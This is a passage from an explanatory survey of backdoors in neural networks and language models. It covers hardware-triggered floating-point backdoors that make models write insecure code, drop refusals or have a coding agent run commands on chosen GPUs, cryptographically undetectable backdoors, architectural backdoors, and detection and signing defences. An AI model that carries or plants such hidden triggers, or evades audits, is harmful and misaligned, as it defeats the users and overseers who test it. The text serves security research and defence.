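16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1

With 64 bits, both orders of addition give 1. A graphics card splits a long sum into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the card, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) computed the same sum on two NVIDIA cards. The correct answer was 1, but the A100 gave 0.99999994 and the H100 gave 0.99999905.

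Differences this small almost never change a network's answer by accident, but an attacker can design a network that magnifies them.

### A backdoor that formal verification missed

Formal verification tries to prove that a network has some property, for example that no slight change to a particular image can alter its label. Many verifiers do this by calculating ranges. If an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and is multiplied by a weight of 2, the product lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The verifier carries such ranges through every layer. The proof is complete if the lowest possible score for the right class is higher than the highest possible score for any other class.

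The proof applies to an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited the difference between that network and the one that actually runs. They gave a handwritten-digit classifier a neuron that computes the first of the two sums above, and further neurons that use its result as a switch. The sum is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and the classifier is 98.11% accurate. In 32-bit arithmetic the sum is 0, so the switch changes the classifier's answers and accuracy falls to 0.11%.

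The team tried eight leading verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images, and none reliably caught a backdoor of this kind. More accurate arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because the sum's exact value is 1, the harmless setting.

They also built three backdoors that respond to the order of addition. All ten verifier configurations caught the easiest, four caught the second, and none caught the hardest. The hardest never activated in any of the eight combinations of hardware, library and batch size tested, so it is weaker evidence of a practical danger than the precision backdoor. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still catch it, because it is hard to list every order a complex system might use. A simple scan of the weights might do better than the verifiers here, because a weight of almost 17 million would stand out in an ordinary network.

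A verifier could give a valid guarantee if it copied the deployed system's precision, rounding and order of addition exactly. If the order varies from run to run, the verifier would have to cover every possible order. The team suspects that finding the worst order is computationally intractable. They didn't build such a verifier.

### Training a model to recognise its hardware

An attacker can also use training to enlarge existing differences between machines. Möller and colleagues adjusted image classifiers until one chosen photograph lay almost exactly on the boundary between two classes, then reordered or slightly changed the weights until the classifier labelled the photograph differently on two graphics cards. The attack worked in at least 94% of attempts for nearly every pair of cards, and the classifiers typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. But it affects only photographs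 the attacker picks in advance, and it became unreliable with more than four per model.

Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction for language models in *FloatDoor*. They first trained some layers to amplify the numerical difference between two machines until it formed a clear internal signal, whatever the prompt. They then trained later layers to write insecure code when the signal indicated the target machine. On a set of difficult programming tasks, the altered Qwen3-8B wrote vulnerable code 49.0% of the time on an A100 and 15.7% on an H200, compared with 11.8% before the second stage of training. An auditor testing the model on an H200 would therefore see only a small increase in vulnerable code. Loose and colleagues add that particular kinds of hardware are concentrated in certain countries and organisations, so an attacker could choose victims by the hardware they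 use.

### Weight2Shell

CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) relies on some systems treating numbers very close to zero as zero, rather than on differences in the order of addition. CertiK, which sells security services to blockchain companies, doubled 4,096 such numbers, each 2⁻¹³⁰ or its negative, on a Mac and on an NVIDIA A100. The A100 computed every product correctly, while the Mac returned zero every time.

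Many neurons in a language model multiply two values, one of which acts as a gate. Later weights can enlarge the product if it is tiny, but not if it is exactly zero. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), CertiK trained a gate whose contribution depends on the machine running the model.

CertiK then connected an altered Qwen2.5-7B to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and typed "hello Mr Andersen". Codex opened the Calculator program when the model ran on the Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on the A100. The weight files on the two machines had identical checksums, and nothing in the model looked up the device's name. Opening Calculator was a harmless stand-in for a command an attacker might choose.

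In another experiment, the model misbehaved on the A100 rather than the Mac. Antipov (2026), in *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа*, reports that the original Qwen2.5-14B refused all 20 test requests on both machines. The altered model still refused them on the Mac, but none of its 20 answers on the A100 contained the usual refusal phrases. With 18 further requests, such phrases appeared in 17 answers on the Mac and none on the A100. CertiK's automatic check looked only for those phrases, so it doesn't show how many requests the model fulfilled. Still, the two experiments together suggest that an attacker can choose the machine on which a model misbehaves.

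### Small changes that switch the effect on or off

Backdoors that depend on the order of addition can be very sensitive to how the model runs. The table shows model accuracy (%) with Szász and colleagues' easiest order backdoor under two software libraries. An accuracy of 0.11% means the backdoor was active.

| Batch size | PyTorch, main processor | PyTorch, graphics card | Flux, main processor | Flux, graphics card |
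|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 98.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 98.11 | 0.11 | 98.11 |

An engineer who tested this classifier with PyTorch on a graphics card, ten images at a time, would find no problem. But the classifier would mislabel nearly every image in a service that used the same card and library to process one image at a time.

This sensitivity also makes some of the attacks fragile. Changing the batch size disabled some of Möller and colleagues' backdoors. Running the classifiers partly at lower precision left 10% to 25% of the backdoors working, and one more step of training on clean images left fewer than 6%. For *FloatDoor*, Loose and colleagues tested a simpler version of their attack, in which the model outputs an invisible marker that identifies the machine. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic, or deleting the smallest 10% of the weights, reduced its success from 100% to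 below 1% and hardly affected the model's abilities. They acknowledge that an attacker who expected these measures might get around them. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic also doesn't stop every attack of this kind, because Möller and colleagues' backdoors worked well in it.

Weight2Shell seems more robust. Antipov reports that the difference in behaviour persisted when CertiK ran the models with other software, MLX-LM and vLLM. This makes sense, since whether a system keeps or discards a tiny number shouldn't depend on the order in which it adds numbers.

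### Testing the model where it will run

These researchers largely agree on the practical advice to test a model in the form and environment in which people will use it. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues told users to evaluate the quantised version before relying on it, and asked hubs such as Hugging Face to do the same for the models they host. *AGENTQ* recommends running the same checkpoint at full precision and in every quantised setting, and investigating any difference in behaviour. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* proposes the same comparison for adapters, because the weights of its malicious adapter looked statistically normal. CertiK advises repeating the tests after any change to the hardware, drivers or software used to run the model.

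A test of this kind would easily catch the insecure-code models, which misbehave on ordinary requests once converted. The *AGENTQ* backdoor needs a trigger as well as conversion, so the paper suggests combining the comparison with a search for triggers. Testers also have to interpret any differences, because quantisation makes untampered models somewhat worse too, especially at 2 bits. A company that rents computing power may not always know which card will process a given request, and would then have to test on every type its provider uses. CertiK therefore also recommends limiting what an agent may do, to reduce the damage from any backdoor the tests miss.

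## A backdoor proved to be undetectable

Some backdoors pass every test a user could realistically run, on any machine and in any number format. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can plant such a backdoor in any classifier if the user can only submit inputs and see the outputs. For some simple networks, they also proved that reading all the weights doesn't help the user detect the backdoor.

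Most research on backdoors shows only that an attack got past particular detectors, and a better detector may catch it later. A proof of undetectability covers every efficient detector, including those nobody has invented yet. But this one assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Much of modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions.

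The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on old applications. But the company could plant a backdoor and secretly sell customers a way to get any loan approved by changing a few of the last digits of the amount they request.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure with the attacker's, which produces a secret key as well as a network. An examiner receives a network from one of the two procedures and has to decide which it was. The examiner's advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

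| P(answers "backdoored" when it is) − P(answers "backdoored" when it isn't) |

An examiner who guesses has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient examiner has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the examiner's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, where n is a number, such as the length of a signature, that sets the strength of the cryptography. "Negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

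In black-box undetectability, the examiner can choose inputs and see the outputs but can't look inside the network. In white-box undetectability, the examiner also gets a complete description of the network, including every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger because a white-box examiner can also run every black-box test.

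### A classifier that checks for a signature

The first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret signing key computes a signature for a message, and anyone can check it with a public verification key. In a toy version of RSA, a well-known scheme, anyone can check a signature by cubing it, dividing by 33 and seeing whether the remainder equals the message. The signature 16 is valid for the message 4, because 16³ is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. The owner computes 16 by raising 4 to a secret power, 7, and taking the remainder after dividing by 33.

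A forger could find 16 by trying every number up to 33, but nobody knows a practical way to find the signature when the divisor has hundreds of digits. Real schemes also scramble the message first, because otherwise a forger could pick a signature and work out a message to fit it.

The attacker builds the public check into the classifier, which treats each input as a message w, the answer y that the attacker wants, and a space for a signature s.

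- If s is a valid signature of w and y together, the classifier answers y.
- Otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer.

To use the backdoor, the attacker signs w and y and writes the signature into the third part. The input must be large enough to hold the signature. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, so hiding a 512-bit signature in their lowest bits would change at most about 0.3% of them, each by one level.

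The altered classifier and the original can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Anyone who finds an input on which they differ without having the signing key has therefore forged a signature, and there is no efficient way to do this if the signature scheme is secure. So a tester without the key will see only the original classifier's answers, except with negligible probability.

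The argument holds even if the tester has the original classifier to compare with. Reading the altered network's weights doesn't help the tester find an input on which the two classifiers differ, because the weights contain only the public verification key. If the bank caught one fraudulent application, it would have evidence of a backdoor, but it still couldn't forge a signature for another application. The theorem assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

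However, the construction isn't white-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide the signature check, so someone who studies the network's structure may find it. They do show that the check needs only four layers with a suitable signature scheme. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) later extended the construction to image classification.

### Random weights with a hidden pattern

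For the white-box result, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The main theorem covers random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer. Training draws that layer's weights at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and never changes them. It adjusts only the output weights. Each hidden neuron computes

cos(2π(g·x + b))

where x is the input, g is the neuron's list of random weights, g·x is the weighted sum and b is a random shift. The network multiplies each cosine by an output weight and adds up the results. The sign of the total decides between two classes.

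The attacker chooses a secret key k, a list of mostly zeros with as many numbers as the input. They then draw each neuron's weights g so that g·k is almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers. Adding k to an input therefore shifts the angle in every cosine by a half turn plus some number of full turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. The table shows this for two neurons with output weights of 0.6 and −0.5.

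| Neuron | g·x + b | g·k | Cosine for x | Cosine for x + k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Second | 0.3 | −1.5 | −0.31 | 0.31 |

The total changes from 0.64 to −0.64, so the network outputs the other class. In an honestly trained network, adding k would shift the cosines by unrelated amounts.

An examiner can see the pattern only by looking along the direction of k, and there are too many directions to try them all. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling these weights from honest ones would require solving the "continuous learning with errors" problem. Earlier work had shown that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such lattice problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points. The theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve these lattice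 problems, even on a quantum computer.

The bank could supply the training data, demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on it, and still receive a backdoored network. To prevent this, it would also have to supply the random numbers or make sure the company drew them honestly.

A second version covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Their random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction than along others, and detecting this is an instance of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that this version's guarantee is weaker, because the examiner's advantage tends to zero as the network grows, but too slowly to count as negligible.

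The cosine backdoor is easier to copy than the signature one. Because the key is the same for every input, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and get k. The key may also be less useful than it seems. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that somebody without the key can efficiently produce inputs that fool the network even more effectively. The theorem guarantees that the backdoor is hidden, but not that only the attacker can fool the network.

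### Limits of the theorems

The theorems prove that some backdoors are undetectable, but they don't cover every backdoor. Lazarus, for example, has no proof of undetectability, and its creators' detector caught most of their edits.

The white-box theorem doesn't cover large language models, which have many layers and whose weights start out random and change during training. The proof requires the hidden weights to stay as the attacker drew them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive ordinary training. The signature theorem is more general, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who examines the weights.

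The theorems also don't rule out detection by comparison with a trusted original, because the white-box examiner receives only one network. Someone who could repeat the training with honestly recorded random numbers would see at once that the hidden weights were different. Comparing the two files would also reveal the signature backdoor's extra check, though comparing the networks' answers would not. People who download a copy of a published model can therefore check it against the publisher's file, but the bank has never had a clean version to compare.

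Finally, the guarantees describe what happens as n grows. They don't give the chance of detection for a network of a particular size.

### Later constructions and their conditions

In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a wider class of networks and to language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that do the same thing. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use, and that even the honest models in the proof must contain obfuscated circuits. Ordinary language models contain no such circuits, so finding one would be suspicious.

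Draguns and colleagues took a different approach in the same year, building language-model backdoors that no efficient method can activate without the key, even with access to the weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, these backdoors aren't fully white-box undetectable. An examiner might therefore recognise that a model had been altered without being able to discover what activates the backdoor.

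Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted a backdoor with a white-box proof of undetectability in image classifiers already trained by someone else. They added a faint signal along secret directions in the final layers, so that a trigger leads to the attacker's chosen class, and covered the signal with random noise. They proved that telling the backdoored classifier from a clean copy with only the noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The proof also requires that the original classifier nearly always chooses its answer by a clear margin, so that the noise alone doesn't change its answers.

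The proof holds even if the examiner knows the original weights. Comparing the files would show that somebody had changed the classifier, but adding harmless noise would produce similar differences. This matters on public hubs, where many models are altered versions of others. A user who expects an exact copy can still reject any file that differs. Eggen and colleagues object that a noisy copy isn't a fair substitute for a clean model, because honest training doesn't produce such weights.

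Making the backdoor provably undetectable made the attack somewhat less effective. Across nine combinations of network and image collection, the average attack success rate ranged from 61% to 99.6%, and accuracy fell by 0.2 to 9.1 percentage points. OneFlip, which has no proof of undetectability, generally did better on both measures.

Eggen and colleagues' own attack strengthens a direction that a trained ResNet-18 or vision transformer already uses to separate two classes. They conjecture that the attack is undetectable to an examiner who has no clean model for comparison, but they haven't proved it.

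Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for some deep networks, one that holds even against an examiner with unlimited computing power. It has three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that turns n input values into a smaller number, m, and training never changes it.
- The later layers neither greatly enlarge nor greatly shrink the differences between inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

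Unlike the others, this backdoor lets the attacker create two different inputs with nearly the same output by adding the key to an input. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody without the key can efficiently find such a pair.

The examiner's advantage is at most roughly √(m/n), where n is the number of inputs to the first layer and m is the number of outputs. In the team's demonstration on small pictures of clothes, the first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers. That gives a bound of 0.57, which is only a weak guarantee. A bound of 0.01 would require a first layer with 10,000 times as many inputs as outputs. The team left a precise calculation for real networks to later work.

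### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't find a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed smoothing, which means running the network on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and averaging the outputs. If the outputs always lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, a change to the input can alter the average by at most

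(e√2 / σ) × size of the change, or about 3.84 × size / σ

With σ = 10, a trigger of size 1 can move the average by at most 0.38, which is too little to reverse a clear decision. This limit holds for any network, even a maliciously designed one. For a trigger of size 10, the limit is 3.84, which guarantees nothing because the range from −1 to 1 is only 2 wide.

The user therefore needs to know roughly how large the trigger could be, and an attacker who knows σ can use a larger one. Raising σ to guard against larger triggers also makes the network less accurate. The theorem limits the added error to 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input values and L is how quickly the correct answer can change as the input changes. This limit applies only if the correct answers vary smoothly and the inputs are spread evenly over some region. Otherwise, the user can still measure the smoothed network's accuracy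 and decide whether it is good enough.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computing. By Goldwasser and colleagues' formula, estimating the average with 95% confidence takes about 74,000 runs for each input if the error must be within 0.01, and about 740 if it can be as large as 0.1. They call the method very efficient because the number of runs doesn't grow with the size of the network.

Further training is a less dependable way to remove the backdoor. The signature check rejects every ordinary input, so training on ordinary data typically leaves its weights unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to protect a whole network from training by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight can affect only one copy's vote, so the result stays the same, every gradient is zero and training changes nothing. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would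 probably notice that its outputs never changed.

Attempts to remove the newer backdoors had mixed results. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored classifiers for 20 passes through 1% of the training data. This cut the attack success rate from 61% to 22% on a ResNet-18 that recognised traffic signs, but left it at 99% or more on two other classifiers. Eggen and colleagues tried removing inactive neurons, limiting the size of weights and adding noise to the weights, but none of these disabled their backdoor without making the model unusable.

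A simpler remedy for the cosine backdoor is to draw new random weights for the hidden layer and retrain the output weights. The bank would need the training data and the ability to run the training, which it had paid the company to do.

### Backdoors in the architecture

Resetting all the weights and retraining on clean data removes a backdoor stored only in the weights, but not one built into the network's architecture, which sets the operations the network performs and how they connect. In an architectural backdoor, the attacker adds a branch that detects a trigger and then overrides the normal result. The branch relies on fixed operations instead of learned weights, so it works again once the network is retrained.

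*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset a network's weights and retrained it on clean ImageNet photographs. Attacks using the backdoor built into the network's architecture still succeeded 96.2% of the time, while the success rate for an ordinary backdoor stored in the weights fell below 2%.

Attackers can also use an extra branch to target other users. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch, and Küchler and colleagues designed branches that let one user read or alter another's results within the same batch.

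An examiner can look for an extra branch by comparing the network's operations with the published design. This may catch a simple branch, but an attacker can split the logic across many layers so that no single part looks malicious. In Langford and colleagues' study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. The attacker can also insert the branch through the compiler, the program that converts a model for a particular chip, so that it doesn't appear in the source code developers review.

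Users can sometimes remove an architectural backdoor without finding it, by rebuilding the network from a trusted copy of the design and loading only the weights from the downloaded model. This works only if the compiler is also trustworthy, and it does not remove any backdoor in the weights.

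## How altered weights are detected

Most of the alterations described so far leave a trace in the file, the pattern of the weights, the server's memory or the model's answers. An operator can look for these traces when a model arrives, before it goes into service and while it runs. However, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors evade every efficient test.

### Hashes and signatures

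A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. With SHA-256, a common choice, the number has 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that hash. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. For example, "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit in the usual text encoding:

| Text | Start of its SHA-256 hash |
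|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

Over the whole length, 125 of the 256 bits differ. One flipped bit in a 140-gigabyte checkpoint has the same effect.

The operator also needs to know the correct hash, but an attacker who can replace a checkpoint on a website can usually replace the hash printed beside it. Publishers therefore sign the hash with a key that the attacker doesn't have. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard for this. The publisher lists every file in a release with its hash and signs the list, so a single check covers all the files (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

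A signature should cover more than the weights, because a release also contains configuration files and templates, which set how a program presents a conversation to the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that depends on altered templates, which a signature on the weights alone doesn't cover. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs stops the attack.

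Adoption of the OpenSSF signing standard is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model hub Kaggle has also built in the standard. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, by Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), found a weaker system at Hugging Face. Developers there signed individual changes to a model's files, so one model could contain both signed and unsigned changes. Only 20.2% of the signatures were sound, compared with 68.5% at Maven, a Java software registry that requires signatures and has them on nearly all its packages. The developer of *modelvet*, a tool for checking Hugging Face downloads, still calls the OpenSSF standard "essentially unadopted" there.

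A signature also helps only if somebody checks it. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, notes that operators still have to set up this check by hand on the usual download route. The check adds less time if the computer hashes the model during the download. In Kliukovkin's tests, a 140-gigabyte model took 37 minutes to download. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read the whole model from disk again.

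Some models are larger than a terabyte, and every fine-tuned or converted version needs a new hash and signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) therefore proposes computing the hashes on the graphics card.

### Tampering before the signature

If an engineer alters a model before the company signs it, the altered version gets a valid signature. An attacker who controls the storage can swap in an older release with a known flaw, or a different model from the same publisher, and the signature will still be valid. Kliukovkin's proposed check guards against some of these swaps by also requiring the expected model name and, where possible, the version.

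Quantisation creates another gap, because the publisher usually signs the original weights, while many people run a smaller copy that somebody else made. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but a dishonest person can also sign a tampered copy. A user could check the copy by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, but the repository may not record enough detail to do so. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of GGUF models and found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly.

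This is partly because GGUF has no field for the compiler and processor settings, which can change how weights are rounded. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four repositories and couldn't recreate any of the main 4-bit files from the published information. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched bit for bit. They also found one compiler setting that made all the machines they tested produce the same file and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

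A matching file proves that nobody tampered with the weights during conversion, but this check would miss an original model that somebody had designed to misbehave after rounding.

### Comparison with the base model

An operator who has a trusted copy of the base model can subtract its weights from those of the altered version. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly, while planting a neuron makes large changes to a few weight vectors, the lists of weights going into or out of a single neuron. The invented numbers below show how far each neuron's weights have moved, as a percentage of their original size.

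| Neuron | Harmless fine-tuning | Planted neuron | Planted neuron, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 140 | 141 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.8 |

Neuron 3 still stands out after further training. The operator has to look at the largest changes, because in a layer of 12,000 neurons this edit would raise the average change by only about 0.01 percentage points.

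The comparison works less well on backdoors planted by training. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026), a November study from Microsoft, introduces a scanner called Neural Sentinel. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B with the original. The z-score in the table is how many standard deviations the largest change is above the average change.

| Version | Blocks of weights changed | Largest z-score |
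|---|---|---|
| Backdoor edited into the weights | 3 | 20.4 |
| Backdoor trained in with poisoned examples | 196 | 14.6 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 196 | 14.1 |

The scanner treats any score above 3 as unusual, so it flagged all three versions, including the harmless one. The number of changed blocks distinguishes the edited backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning, but the trained backdoor looks almost the same as the harmless version. With only one model of each kind, the study can't show how often this happens, but it suggests the comparison should catch Lazarus-style edits more easily than the backdoors that Syros and colleagues trained into coding agents.

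The check requires little beyond a second download, but the operator has to know which base model to download. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face had a declared base model. An uploader can also name the wrong one. The comparison also won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

### Inspection without a reference copy

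When no trusted copy exists, an operator can still look for odd patterns within the weights. Zeng and colleagues, who created Lazarus, first asked two AI agents to do this. They gave each agent one checkpoint at a time and up to two hours to inspect and run it, with no original for comparison and no hint about the trigger or the location of the edit. The set contained 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. The table gives percentages, and the remaining audits ended without a decision.

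| Auditor | Edited, judged edited | Edited, judged clean | Clean, judged edited | Clean, judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1 | 41.2 | 1.9 | 93.2 |

Astra never declared any model clean, edited or not. Opus declared two-fifths of the edited models clean.

The team then studied how the agents recognised the edits and turned the agents' methods into a faster detector. A planted neuron has to stay inactive on ordinary text and outweigh the rest of the model when it fires. The detector therefore looks for neurons in the last feed-forward block with unusually large or small weights, and for output weights that strongly favour one token. It also checks whether two sets of a neuron's input weights point in nearly the same direction, because the simplest version of Lazarus makes them identical.

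The detector combines five such measurements. In a test on 35 edited and 31 clean models kept out of its training, it caught 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. That false-alarm rate is based on only three flagged models, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. All the edited models were variants of three base models altered with Lazarus, so the detector may do worse on other kinds of edit.

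Even if the rates hold, most alarms will be false when tampering is rare. Suppose a hub scans 10,000 checkpoints and 10 of them contain an edit:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 10 × 0.914 ≈ 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 9,990 × 0.097 ≈ 969 | 9,021 | 9,990 |

The hub gets about 978 alarms, and fewer than 1% of them are real. The same detector would be far more useful to an investigator who already suspected that half the models in a group had been altered, because about 90% of the alarms would then be real.

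A hub could pass the 978 flagged models to Astra for a second check. At the rates in the audit table, Astra would confirm about seven of the nine tampered models and misclassify about nine clean ones as tampered, leaving about 16 for a person to examine. The real result would probably be worse, because both the detector and Astra could mistake a clean model with odd weights for a tampered one. The audits could also take almost 2,000 hours of machine time, although many can run at once.

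### Searching for an unknown trigger

A scanner can also try to make the hidden behaviour appear. Neural Cleanse does this for image classifiers, but Zeng and colleagues point out that such methods assume a fixed target class, whereas a backdoored agent writes a whole command, and only in certain contexts. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens also gives 22.5 billion possible two-token triggers to search.

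Neural Sentinel tests a much smaller set of tokens. It inserts rare and special tokens into ordinary conversations and checks the replies for requests to run programs, open files or download something. It does not carry out these requests. In one altered model, it found a token that produced a request to open Notepad. In another, six tokens produced requests to open a calculator.

Tanveer tried the scanner on 22 models, five of which contained backdoors. It labelled four of the five "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so only the "backdoored" label helped users tell backdoored models from clean ones. The scans took 7 to 146 seconds.

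None of the 17 clean models got the stronger label, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 16%. Tanveer also adjusted the scanner's rules while looking at these models, after false alarms that included one for a harmless tutorial, so the scanner may do worse on new models. It would probably also miss many Lazarus backdoors, because their triggers can be ordinary strings such as "yml".

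Another method relies on models repeating parts of their training data. Tanveer had the backdoored versions of Llama-3.2-3B generate 39 texts each. The version with the trained backdoor produced the attacker's target phrase in 31 of them, but never the trigger. The version with the edited backdoor produced neither, which makes sense because it was never trained on examples it could memorise. For these two models, generating texts was therefore the best way to detect the trained backdoor, while comparing weights was the best way to detect the edited one.

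### Testing the model's behaviour

Ordinary test questions reveal severe damage almost immediately. A model that normally answers 80% of questions correctly has about a one in ten million chance of getting ten in a row wrong. Smaller losses take more questions to detect. An operator needs roughly 3,000 to notice a drop from 80% to 78% with reasonable reliability.

A backdoor may not lower the score at all, and more questions help only if one of them contains the trigger. If each test question contains it with probability p, the chance that N questions all miss it is

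(1 − p)ᴺ

If a trigger occurs in one question in a million, a test of 10,000 questions has a 99% chance of missing it. If the trigger is a long random string known only to the attacker, testing could continue for years without finding it.

Tanveer's work also shows that a short test can miss a backdoor. An editing program put one in Phi-2, a small language model, in 332 seconds by changing about 0.0002% of its weights. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. But comparing the two sets of weights gave a z-score of 226, far above the threshold of 3, so an operator with the original file could easily have found the edit.

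### Checks while the model runs

A model can still be altered after it passes all these checks. Kliukovkin notes that another program with access to the same storage could change the downloaded files between the check and their use. When only the model server restarts, it may reload those files without a new check.

To detect changes to weights in memory, the operator can compute a checksum of the weights when the server loads them and recompute it at intervals. A checksum is a short number computed from data, like a hash, although some checksums are simpler and easier to forge. These checks are needed because error-correcting memory (ECC) treats a deliberate write as normal, and Rotated Robustness makes bit flips less harmful but doesn't report them.

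If the operator checks the weights every hour, an alteration made at a random time would affect answers for half an hour on average before the operator found out. An attacker who restored the old weights before the next check would go undetected.

The attacker may also tamper with the check itself. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers that a compiler had turned into stand-alone programs. Flipping a single bit in a program's instructions could make it skip the checksum comparison. On average, 2.9% of the instruction bits could, if flipped, reduce a classifier to guessing without any change to the weights.

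BitShield, a defence by Chen and colleagues, monitors the network for abnormal calculations. It also computes a checksum of the program's instructions and uses it as a key to unlock numbers the monitoring needs. If an attacker changes the instructions, the key is wrong and the monitoring raises an alarm. Chen and colleagues tested BitShield only on compiled image classifiers, where it stopped 97.5% of attempted attacks and slowed the classifiers by 2.5%. These figures may not apply to a large language model on a graphics card.

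Stojaczyk and Tinoco monitor the code that writes to graphics memory. Their company's sensor links each program that starts on the graphics card to the Python code that launched it. In their demonstration, a malicious module edited the weights when the model switched from training mode to the mode for answering questions, and the sensor could identify that module. In October 2026, the company was still researching how to detect the weight change itself. The sensor would probably miss Eclypsium's attack, in which a separate device wrote to memory without starting any program on the graphics card.

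Hardware attestation relies on a chip with a built-in secret key. The chip hashes the software as it starts, and also hashes the model file if the operator has set this up. An outside verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old reply. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the hashes with an approved list.

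This catches the wrong software or the wrong file at startup, but not later changes in memory. It also requires suitable hardware and trust in the chip's manufacturer. Liu and Tsai mention that the hardware could also sign a statement recording which program converted which original model. A user could then check where a quantised copy came from without repeating the conversion.

### Testing a service from outside

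A customer who pays for access to a model normally sees only its answers. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif points out that signatures on model files don't cover those answers. Sharif proposes signing each answer to tie it to a particular model version, but says no working service does this yet.

Until services do, a customer with a trusted copy of the model can compare the two statistically. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so one different answer proves nothing. Suppose the trusted copy names "apple" 70% of the time when somebody asks it for a fruit. The customer asks the service 100 times and gets "apple" 52 times. If the service ran the same model in the same way, the expected number would be 70, with a standard deviation of

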